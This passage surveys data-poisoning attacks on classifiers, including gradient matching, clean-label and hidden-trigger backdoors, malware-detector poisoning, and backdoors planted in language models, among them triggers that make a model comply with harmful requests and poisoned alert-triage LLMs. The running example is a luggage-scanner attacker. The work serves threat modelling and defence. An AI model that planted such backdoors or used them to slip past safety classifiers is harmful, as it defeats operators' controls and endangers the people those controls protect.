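The convex polytope search makes little further progress once the target is just inside the hull, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by giving all the poisons equal weight, so the search continues until their average reaches the target. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest step, which cut the time to make five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47. On frozen networks, a version that took 88 minutes had a success rate about 7 percentage points higher than the convex polytope attack's. When every layer was trained, the gain was about 27 points, and the attack took 98 minutes instead of 1,180. Researchers still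 test defences, including the one by Han and colleagues, against both Bullseye Polytope and feature collision.

An attacker who doesn't know the network has to make larger changes to the images. In these experiments the perturbation bound was 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. When Aghakhani and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, close to the 2 levels in 255 that had been enough against a known network, the success rate on frozen networks fell from 42.5% to 4.5%. The success rate also fell, to between 20% and 25%, when the substitute networks shared no training images with the operator's network. With the bound at 0.1, using more poisons raised the success rate from 28% with three to 58% with ten.

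Their result about camera angles may be the most useful one for the luggage attacker. A bag never reaches the scanner in exactly the position shown in the attacker's picture, and a poison designed around one picture may not work on another. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of cars taken from all sides, and aimed the poisons at the average description of five views of the same car instead of a single view. On a frozen network, this raised the success rate for views the attacker hadn't used by more than 16 percentage points, to just under 50%, still with only five poisons. The supplier's employee might therefore succeed with a handful of pictures of the bag from different sides, if the bag's contents stay in place.

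## How poisons can survive training from scratch

Feature collision places a poison near the target in a feature space that the attacker can compute in advance. If the operator trains the network *from scratch*, starting every layer from random values, that feature space doesn't exist yet when the attacker makes the poison. Two training runs on the same images will also produce different feature spaces. The attacker therefore needs poisons that influence how the network trains.

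How much this matters depends on how people build classifiers. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, studied only transfer learning because they consider training today's large networks from scratch impractical. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, worried more about training from scratch, which often uses scraped images, than about adapting an existing network, which usually takes only a small, well-curated dataset. An operator could build a luggage scanner's classifier either way.

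### Two nested problems

Suppose the attacker can alter P of the N training images. Let Δᵢ be the change to image xᵢ, with one number per pixel value and none larger than ε in either direction. For images the attacker can't touch, Δᵢ is zero. To get the target xᵗ allowed, the attacker has to solve two problems, one inside the other:

Outer problem: choose Δ to minimise L(F(xᵗ, θ(Δ)), "allow")

Inner problem: θ(Δ) is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

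As before, F is the network, θ its parameters, L the loss and yᵢ the correct label. The inner problem is the operator's ordinary training on a dataset that includes the altered images, which produces the parameters θ(Δ). The outer loss is low when the network with those parameters confidently allows the target.

The 2012 attack on support vector machines directly solved a problem of this kind. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) solves one for models that predict a number, and retrains the model every time the attacker adjusts the poisons.

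For a deep network, this takes far more computation. To improve a poison by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each pixel would alter the target's loss at the end of training. A pixel affects the first training step, which affects the second, and so on through thousands of steps. The usual way to trace this effect backwards is to store the intermediate results of every operation, which would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would have to repeat the whole calculation after each adjustment, and might still not find the best possible poison.

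Poisons that are optimal for one training run might fail in the next, because the attacker doesn't know the random values the operator's network will start from or the order in which it will process the images.

### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues replaced the full training run with two steps of it, a technique called unrolling. Starting from a partly trained network with parameters θ₀, they compute

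θ₁ = θ₀ − α g(θ₀, Δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α g(θ₁, Δ)

where α is the step size and g is the gradient of the training loss on data that includes the poisons. They then adjust Δ slightly, in the direction that most lowers the target's loss at θ₂.

Huang and colleagues unroll only two training steps, whereas earlier attempts on deep networks unrolled 60 to 200. They argue that the first few steps carry most of the useful information, while numerical errors build up over longer stretches. A poison tuned to one long run also tends to work only on that run.

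Even with two steps, poisons made on a single network failed to work on others, so the researchers averaged the target's loss over 24 networks, each at a different stage of training. Between adjustments, every network trained for one more epoch (a full pass through the data), and any that reached the last stage restarted from new random values.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 and also shifted the colours slightly. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. The drawback was that one attack needed about as much computing as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, by Geiping and colleagues' estimate.

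### Matching gradients

Training on the target itself, mislabelled "allow", would change the parameters in the way the attacker wants. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced, tries to produce the same change with correctly labelled images of safe bags.

Let gₜ be the gradient of the target's loss with the label "allow", and gₚ the sum of the gradients of the poisons' losses with their own, correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisons to minimise

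1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary too much during training to be matched throughout.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and gₜ is (3, 4). An unaltered safe bag has the gradient (4, −3), so the cosine is 0, and a small training step on that bag leaves the target's loss roughly unchanged. The attacker then changes the bag's pixels until its gradient is (4, 3). The cosine rises to 0.96, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the target's loss by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The picture still shows a safe bag and its label is still correct, but training the network to allow the bag also moves it towards allowing the target.

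The clean images in the batch also contribute to the gradient. If they contribute (−2, −2), the total gradient is (2, 1), and the step still lowers the target's loss, by 0.10. If they contribute (−4, −4), perhaps because they include prohibited bags that resemble the target, the total is (0, −1) and the loss rises by 0.04. So the poisons have to lower the target's loss by more than the clean images raise it.

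To make the poisons, Geiping and colleagues took one network already trained on clean data and kept its parameters fixed. They adjusted random perturbations in 250 steps, cutting back any change that exceeded ε. They did this eight times from different random starts and kept the set with the best alignment. Unlike feature collision, the calculation uses the parameters of every layer. The only images it uses are the target and those being poisoned, so the luggage supplier's employee wouldn't need the operator's other 80,000 images, just a practice scanner trained on similar ones.

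### Why alignment can be enough

Geiping and colleagues also proved a proposition about when ordinary training lowers the target's loss. Let g be the gradient of the operator's whole training loss, and γ the angle between g and gₜ. A gradient descent step of size α lowers the target's loss if

α C < b · cos γ · ‖gₜ‖ / ‖g‖

Here C limits how quickly gₜ can change as the parameters move, and b is any fixed number below 1. (The paper's statement of the proposition has the last fraction upside down, but its proof has it right.) In other words, the two gradients must point in broadly the same direction, and the step must be short enough that gₜ changes little along the way. If cos γ also stays above a fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, gₜ shrinks towards zero and the target's loss levels off.

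The proposition's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned at almost every step. The attacker arranges alignment for only one set of parameters, but the operator's network will pass through thousands of others. The attacker also aligns only the poisons' gradient, whereas the proposition is about the gradient of all the training data. Even if the loss levels off, it isn't necessarily low. The proposition therefore explains how the attack can work without guaranteeing that any given poison will succeed.

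Measuring the alignment during training gives better evidence. In a network trained on clean images, the cosine started positive but turned negative, so ordinary training was by then pushing the target away from the attacker's label. In a network trained on the poisoned images, the cosine stayed positive throughout.

### What the attack achieved in 2020

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255, then trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, from scratch. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, but this figure comes from about ten targets with one training run each, so the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%.

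The attack was also larger than the 0.05% suggests. All the poisons came from the category that the attacker wanted the target to join. As Huang and colleagues point out, each of 1,000 equal categories holds 0.1% of the images, so the attacker had altered about half the images in that category. The percentage shouldn't be applied to a scanner with two categories, which is a very different case.

Making the ImageNet poisons took less than four GPU hours, using a network that anyone can download. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the earlier MetaPoison method would have needed over 500 GPU days.

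They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network on uploaded images without revealing its design. This time they poisoned 0.1% of the images and raised ε to 32. They trained five models with one target, an otter that they wanted classified as a Labrador retriever. "Labrador" was among the top five answers in all five models but was the top answer in only one, and only the top answer counts for a permission classifier.

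In a comparison on CIFAR-10, each method poisoned 1% of the images with ε at 16, and a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on the poisoned data. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, the Bullseye Polytope objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%.

The results were weaker on a benchmark with 100 fixed scenarios and ε at 8, especially when the attacker had guessed the wrong network design:

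| Networks used to make the poisons | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Extra copies of the same design hardly helped against the other two designs. Including VGG11 among the practice networks raised the attack's success rate against VGG11 from about 8% to 35%. Here too, keeping the design secret gives little protection if the attacker can include the likely designs among the practice networks.

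As with feature collision, success depends heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes in turn, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but few attempts were close to that average. In 59% of attempts every run succeeded, while in 17% fewer than 40% of runs did. The success rate was 47% for the aeroplanes that clean networks had classified most consistently and 94% for the least consistent, though some of the latter may have needed no poison. Across all ten classes, clean networks already assigned the attacker's chosen class in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class.

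The defences that Geiping and colleagues tried did poorly. Filtering out unusual images was little better than guessing, and training with added noise worked but made the classifier much less accurate.

### Random crops and flips

Most developers use data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops or mirrors each image every time the network trains on it. This usually improves accuracy, and it also disrupts poisons. A perturbation is a pattern of tiny changes designed to produce a particular gradient when each change sits on a particular part of the picture. Mirroring the image or shifting it a few pixels changes how the network responds to the pattern, so the resulting gradient may no longer point towards the target's gradient.

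In the CIFAR-10 tests, poisons made without accounting for data augmentation succeeded every time when the operator trained without it, but only 32.5% of the time when the operator used it.

Geiping and colleagues got around this by randomly shifting, cropping and flipping every poisoned image at each of the 250 steps used to make the poisons. They measured the alignment of the transformed version and worked back through the transformation to decide how to change the original pixels. Over many steps, perturbations that help in only one position tend to cancel out, leaving those that help in most positions. The success rate recovered to 91%, based on ten targets and eight trained networks for each.

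The attacker only has to predict the kinds of transformation the operator uses, not the operator's random choices. Shifts and flips are easy to guess. An unusual transformation might protect better until the attacker learned of it.

### Newer attacks

Han and colleagues tested their 2026 defence against gradient matching, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. Other recent work has made exact gradients practical to compute and extended gradient matching beyond image classifiers.

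Engstrom and colleagues found a way to compute the exact gradient through an entire training run, even for models with billions of parameters. Their method saves a few of the network's states and replays short stretches of training to recover the rest. The gradients for standard training were often infinite or useless, so they altered the training procedure to make its results change more smoothly. They then poisoned 2.5% of CIFAR-10's training images and cut accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one point. The same poisons still lowered the accuracy of a network trained in the standard way by ten points.

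They had much more freedom than the luggage attacker because they could change the labels as well as the pixels, with no limit on how much the pixels changed. They also aimed at overall accuracy instead of one target. But their result weakens the old argument based on the amount of computing required. An attacker who used exact gradients with a small ε and a single target might do better than gradient matching, though they didn't test this.

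Words, unlike pixels, can't be altered by tiny amounts. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) got around this by optimising the probability of each possible word or word fragment at each position, then drawing the poisoned text from those probabilities. They trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisons making up less than 0.005% of the text. The models learned to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although that pairing never appeared in the training data. The purpose was benign, since the owner of a dataset could use the secret to find out whether someone had trained on it.

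A prohibited request to a chatbot would be a harder target than the secret prompts, which were random strings, so no clean training examples counteracted the poisons. Bouaziz and colleagues also counted it as a partial success when a secret word was only among the model's most likely next words. Their method requires the attacker to know how the model splits text into fragments. The poisons read as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality filter flagged all of them.

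The most worrying recent result for a permission classifier involves models that answer questions about images. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacked preference training, in which a model learns from examples that pair an image and a question with a better and a worse answer. One kind of poison was a photograph of a green traffic light, with "green" correctly marked as better than "red". The attack used gradient matching to change the pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255. When 2% of the preference examples were poisoned, the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B described red lights as green in 98% of test photographs, but still got 97% of green lights right. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and feature collision succeeded only 2% of the time.

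These test photographs were unaltered, and the attacker hadn't used any of them to make the poisons. So the attack changed the answer for a whole category of inputs, while the earlier attacks each changed it for one chosen image. The attack was less reliable on other tasks. With 5% of examples poisoned, the same model called red cars blue 66.5% of the time.

But the operator started from public weights instead of training from scratch, so the attacker could align the gradients at the exact point where training would begin. Jian and Yang proved that strong enough alignment at the start reverses the model's preference, without assuming that the gradients stay aligned later. Their proof subtracts a penalty for drift that grows with the number of training steps, so its guarantee is weaker for longer runs.

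## How a planted trigger lets a whole class of prohibited inputs through

A trigger can get many prohibited bags through the luggage scanner, rather than the one that a single-target attack gets through, because the attacker can add the same planted pattern to each bag. The attacker needs control of the prohibited input, but that is rarely an obstacle, since a smuggler packs the bag and a malware author writes the program.

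Evasion attacks also alter the input, but the attacker usually has to compute a new alteration for each input. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) points out that one trigger can work on any input and that the attacker can choose what the trigger looks like. In the paper's example, a pair of black-framed glasses makes a face-recognition system identify any wearer as an administrator. An everyday object like this also tends to keep working when the lighting or camera angle changes.

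An attacker may prefer a trigger that works on fewer inputs. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) showed that existing triggers in malware detectors could be detected, and proposed one that protects only a single author's malware.

### Why correct labels can still teach a false rule

The crude method is to put the pattern on prohibited inputs and label them "permitted". The model then has to learn the pattern, because nothing else in those inputs predicts the label. But a reviewer may notice the false labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech marked "no hate speech". If the attacker uses only permitted inputs, the labels are right, but the model can already predict them from the content, so training does little to teach it the pattern.

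The toy scanner from the first section, with its refusal score s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, shows how an attacker can get around this. Add a third number, x₃, which is 1 if the bag has a certain sticker and 0 if it doesn't, and give it a weight w₃ that starts at 0. One training step on a safe bag with the sticker, correctly labelled "allow", changes w₃ by

−α · σ(s)

where σ(s) is again the model's current probability of refusing the bag. Suppose the step size α is 1. An ordinary safe bag at (0.2, 0.1) scores −1.5, so σ(s) is 0.18 and w₃ falls to −0.18. With the sticker on, the prohibited bag at (1, 0.6) would now score 0.42 instead of 0.6, and the scanner would still refuse it. Now suppose the safe bag is one that the scanner finds suspicious, at (0.9, 0.8). It scores 0.6, σ(s) is 0.65, and w₃ falls to −0.65. The sticker then brings the prohibited bag's score down to −0.05, so the scanner allows it.

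This calculation leaves out the changes to the other two weights, which the rest of the training set largely reverses. Nothing reverses the change to w₃, because no prohibited bag in the set has the sticker. Repeating the step widens the gap between the two cases. The model soon becomes confident about the ordinary bag, so σ(s) for that bag shrinks towards zero, while the suspicious bag keeps lowering w₃ until the sticker outweighs the features that made the bag look prohibited.

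Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found the same effect in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. Even when they stamped a small pattern on 1,250 correctly labelled images, a quarter of a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They then altered the images before stamping them, so that they were hard for a network to classify but a person would still agree with the label. With this change, 75 images were enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time for half the classes.

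Turner and colleagues also found that the network relied heavily on the pattern. It classified the poisoned images correctly during training, but its loss on the same images without the pattern stayed high throughout. Adding a little random noise to the images made the attack more effective, but adding a lot made it fail. They attribute this to very noisy images having no clear features that compete with the pattern, so the network learns only a weak link to the pattern, which fails when the pattern appears on a clear picture of something else.

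The same study also found that random crops and flips stopped the attack when the pattern was in one corner of the image, but strengthened it when the pattern was in all four. The attacker can also use a faint pattern in the training data and a bold one when attacking the trained classifier. Whenever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the bold one succeeded almost every time. A reviewer should therefore expect a planted pattern to be much fainter than the one used in the attack.

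Triggers also help the frequent traveller, who can't edit pixels. The traveller can put the same distinctive object in a safe bag on every trip, and the scans will be genuine and correctly labelled. Judging by the stamped images that hardly worked, 50 scans of obviously safe bags would probably change the scanner very little. Safe bags that the scanner scores as suspicious would change it more. If the operator's prohibited examples contained the same object, training would push the object's weight back up.

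### Triggers that never appear in the training data

A careful reviewer could still find the trigger pattern in those poisons. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, avoided this by adapting feature collision. Each poison collides with a triggered image from another class, rather than with a single target, so the network learns to misclassify triggered images even though no training image contains the trigger.

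One test used a frozen network that separated two kinds of photograph, with one poison for every eight clean images in the chosen class. The network's accuracy on triggered images from the other class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary images was still 98.2%. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture, and the attacker had not seen the test images. The attack was weaker when the operator retrained more layers. Its success rate also fell from 69% to 31% when the trigger had to work on any of 19 other classes instead of one.

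Saha and colleagues also tried a defence called spectral signatures, which looks for training examples that share an unusual direction in feature space. They specified which class contained the poisons and set the defence to discard 135 images. For eight of the ten pairs of classes, it found none of the 100 poisons.

Like other feature collisions, this attack does badly when the operator trains from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested it that way on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε at 16, and it succeeded about 4% of the time. Turner and colleagues' attack had worked on networks trained from scratch in their own experiments, but it did no better than 4% in this test, after Souri and colleagues made its changes fainter to fit the ε bound. Souri and colleagues' own attack used gradient matching, but the poisons had to match the average gradient for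 many triggered images of one class instead of the gradient for a single target. They poisoned the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and retrained their practice network on the poisons several times while crafting them.

This attack succeeded 85% of the time with 1% of the images poisoned, 50% with 0.2% and 25% with 0.1%. Halving ε to 8 reduced the success rate with 1% poisoned from 85% to 37%. On ImageNet the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned, again about half of one category. The two defences that worked best against it on CIFAR-10 cut its success rate to 13–15%, but they also cut the network's accuracy from 92% to about 70%.

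### Malware detectors

Much of the data used to train malware detectors comes from platforms where anyone can submit a program. The platforms label each file by running several antivirus engines on it, and security companies buy the files. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a trigger, waits for companies to train on them, and then releases malware with the same trigger. The attacker can't control the labels but doesn't need to, because "benign" is the correct label for every file submitted.

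The trigger here is a set of values for some of the features that the detector measures. To choose them, the researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushed a decision toward one class or the other. One approach gave influential features values that were rare or that the detector barely associated with either class, so that a few poisoned samples could change how the detector treated those values. The other copied a combination of values found in harmless programs, so that the poisoned samples would resemble those programs.

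The researchers attacked two detectors of Windows malware, each trained on 600,000 programs. One was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a neural network. When the attacker could set any eight of the 2,351 features freely and poisoned 1% of the training files, the best attack made LightGBM allow 97% of the triggered malware that a clean detector had caught. Poisoning 0.25% of the files still let 69% through. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

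An attacker can't freely change every feature of a real program, because changing some would break it. Severi and colleagues found 17 features they could change with a general-purpose tool, and limiting the attacker to these greatly lowered the success rate, as the table below shows. They also built triggers that would work in real PDF and Android files. These succeeded 79% of the time on a PDF classifier with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, and 57% of the time on an Android classifier with 2% poisoned.

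Adding the trigger sometimes stopped malware from working. Of the samples that could take the trigger, only 61–66% still behaved maliciously in a test environment. About a quarter of the harmless programs couldn't take the trigger for LightGBM, usually because they were already too large, but all the others kept their benign label.

The researchers then tested three ways to filter the poisons out. The best was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random again and again and flags the files that end up alone after few splits. These results are for 6,000 poisons and the 17 changeable features:

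| Detector and trigger | Success before filtering | Success after | Poisons removed | Harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare values | 41% | 1% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| LightGBM, blended | 17% | 16% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, rare values | 59% | 0% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, blended | 15% | 20% | 175 | 13,289 |

The forest used only the 32 features that mattered most to the detector, on the assumption that the attacker would use those. When it used every feature, it found about 1% of the poisons. The other two filters missed many poisons and discarded at least 45,000 harmless files each time. Severi and colleagues also assumed that the defender has a small set of files known to be clean. The defence in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) doesn't need such a set, and it reduced attack success in several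 scenarios with few false alarms.

### Effective triggers and hidden ones

Newer results are less reassuring than those figures, which suggest that an attacker must choose between a trigger that works and one that stays hidden. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only their values, using LightGBM and two collections of Windows programs, from 2018 and 2024. They poisoned 1% of the training data and repeated each test three times. They also compared poisoning random harmless programs with poisoning harmless ones that resemble malware.

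The next table gives some of the results for programs that resemble malware. "Caught" is the share of poisons that an isolation forest flagged.

| Values used in the trigger | 2018 success | 2018 caught | 2024 success | 2024 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| High, but within the normal range | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| Of little weight in the decision, and found together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
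| Suggestive of harmless files, and found together | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Copied from typical harmless files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Rare values still reveal the attack, but several subtler triggers worked most of the time and left most of their poisons undetected. The choice of program to poison made an even bigger difference on the 2024 collection, where none of the eight kinds of trigger that Utomo and colleagues tested succeeded more than 17% of the time when the poisoned programs were chosen at random. We would expect this from the toy scanner, since a harmless program that resembles malware is hard to classify without the trigger.

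These success rates come from detectors trained on all the poisoned files, so they don't show what would happen if the operator removed the flagged files and retrained. The attack would presumably fail if the trigger used rare values, but with the subtler triggers at least 70% of the poisoned files would remain. The researchers also changed only the numbers that describe each program and never built the modified programs. A real attacker would probably do worse, since Severi and colleagues' triggers often didn't fit the malware or broke it.

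An attacker can make harmless programs that resemble malware instead of finding them. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, altered harmless programs until the detector rated them as probable malware, without changing what the programs do, and then added a trigger. They tested two detectors that read a program's raw bytes. With 1% of the data poisoned, this method raised the attack's success rate on one detector from about 5% to 65–73%. On the other, the rate rose only from 10% to 14%, which is within the variation between runs. But a stronger trigger from earlier work succeeded against the second detector 65% of the time, and more than 99% of the time when the researchers also altered the programs.

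The alterations could have made antivirus engines label the programs as malware. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of the altered programs to VirusTotal, and only 1% drew warnings from five or more engines, although the detector under attack had given them an average malware score of 0.85. The attack relies on seeing that score after each alteration, so a detector that returned only "allow" or "refuse" would at least be harder to attack this way. Three standard defences gave little protection. One found none of the 320 poisons in the first detector's training data and reduced the detector's accuracy from 99% to 56%.

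### Language models as classifiers

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports false acceptance rates of up to 96% for classifiers that screen prompts to chatbots, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

Some security teams also use language models to sort alerts, where dismissing a malicious alert is a false acceptance. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on about 1,000 invented alerts. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, whose name served as the trigger. All 100 were falsely labelled benign, so this was not a clean-label attack. In the test, both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice.

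The poison accounts for only part of the 100% figure. After training on clean data alone, Llama already dismissed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts and Qwen dismissed 71%. The results also leave unclear whether the poisoned models learned anything about Alice in particular. Both scored 82.7% on the general test, but about 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed everything would have scored about the same. Before any training, Qwen scored 17.3% and dismissed none of Alice's alerts. The 17.3% and 82.7% scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned ones called every alert benign. Knowing how many of other users' malicious alerts the poisoned models dismissed would settle the question, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report it.

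## Estimating how many poisoned examples would be enough

The attacks described so far needed anything from one altered photograph to a few per cent of the training data. Researchers tested them under very different conditions, often ones that favoured the attack, so an operator can't tell whether an attacker could succeed just by comparing the poison budget in the threat model with one of these figures.

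*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks under the same conditions. Each test consisted of 100 attempts, each with a random target and random images to poison, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. In the transfer-learning tests, the operator took a frozen network and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the operator trained a network from scratch, the training set had 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The researchers made the poisons using one network and tested them on that network and on two other designs.

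| Attack | Frozen network, known to the attacker | Frozen network, unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Turner and colleagues' trigger | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

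The last column averages three network designs, and gradient matching again did best on the design the attacker had practised on. Even with 100 attempts, 22 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The paper's appendix also gives lower figures for feature collision on frozen networks, 16% and 3.5%, with no explanation for the difference.

The ranking changes with the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts when the operator trained from scratch, and gradient matching succeeded in 8. The attacker knew the network design in that test.

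### Why feature collision had looked so strong

Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran feature collision much as its inventors had, with 50 poisoned examples and a small network in which the operator retrained every layer. The attack succeeded 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time.

Limiting the change to 8 levels per pixel value cut the success rate to 7%. The original method penalised large changes but set no limit on them, and one of its poisoned images showed a cat that nobody could recognise. Much of the 92% success rate therefore came from images that a careful labeller might have rejected. Using ResNet-18, a more common network, cut the success rate to 4%.

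Mirroring the target image after making the poisons cut the attack's success rate to 7%. This matters for the luggage scanner because the attacker can't be sure which way round the bag will lie. But the convex polytope attack still succeeded 40% of the time on mirrored targets, down from 88%, and an attacker can also design poisons around several views of the bag.

As with gradient matching, an attacker who doesn't know the network's design can develop the poisoned images using several designs. With 250 poisoned images among 2,500, this raised feature collision's success rate on unknown networks from 17% to 69%.

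The paper concludes that networks are much harder to poison if the operator trains them with SGD, the standard form of gradient descent, rather than a variant called Adam. Its results support this for the convex polytope attack, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD when the operator also used data augmentation. But feature collision succeeded 42% of the time with Adam and 51% with SGD, a difference that could easily be chance, so an operator shouldn't count the choice of optimiser as a defence.

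The choice of classes affected feature collision less than one might expect. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on the original paper's usual pair, aeroplanes and frogs, and 92% of the time on random pairs, so the original choice hadn't inflated the success rate. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of classes mattered more for gradient matching. For ships, that attack succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest wrong class and 93% with the easiest. If a scanner can only allow or refuse a bag, the attacker has just one wrong class to aim for, but can still choose which kind of bag to send through.

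### Why 1% can mean almost anything

Researchers usually report the poison budget as a percentage. To test whether the percentage alone is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. With each attack in its original setting, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the rate for Turner and colleagues' trigger attack rose from 6% to 92%. Which of the two attacks is more successful therefore depends on the size of the training set.

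The number of poisons isn't enough information on its own either. The next table combines two of their experiments on feature collision against a known, frozen network. In one, the training set always had 2,500 images. In the other, the training set grew with the number of poisons, so that poisons always made up 1% of it.

| Poisons | Success among 2,500 images | Success when poisons were 1% of the set |
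|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 22% (2,500 images) |
| 50 | 23% | 10% (5,000 images) |
| 100 | 59% | 23% (10,000 images) |
| 250 | 93% | 14% (25,000 images) |

With 250 poisons, the attack nearly always worked in a set of 2,500 images and rarely worked in a set of 25,000, so here the extra clean images did dilute the poison. But in the smaller set, each class had only 250 images and all the poisons came from one class, so the attacker had altered every image in that class. The operator of a permission classifier should therefore calculate the attacker's share of the permitted examples, and preferably of those that resemble the target, as well as the share of the whole set.

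The researchers estimated how many images one outsider might control by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counting how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the category. That is a large share of one category but a very small share of a large dataset. An attacker who buys several expired domains could control more.

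### When the number barely changes

Language models gave a very different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 such documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

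They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, some of which taught it to answer in German when the question contained a trigger. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

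In another test, closer to a permission classifier, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. According to the formula they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in training data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to about 34.

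Each of these poisoned examples contained a visible trigger and a response written by the attacker, which was gibberish, German or compliance with a harmful request. Unlike with small clean-label perturbations, a reviewer who read one would probably notice. The attacker also has to add the trigger to the input later. So neither 250 nor 50–90 is an estimate of how many slightly altered pictures of safe bags would get one unaltered bag through.

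The lack of dilution is less surprising because none of the extra clean data included the trigger, so training on it did not teach the model to stop responding to the trigger. Clean examples that contradict the poisoned behaviour have much more effect. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on another 100 examples of answering German questions in English, the trigger's success rate fell below 30%.

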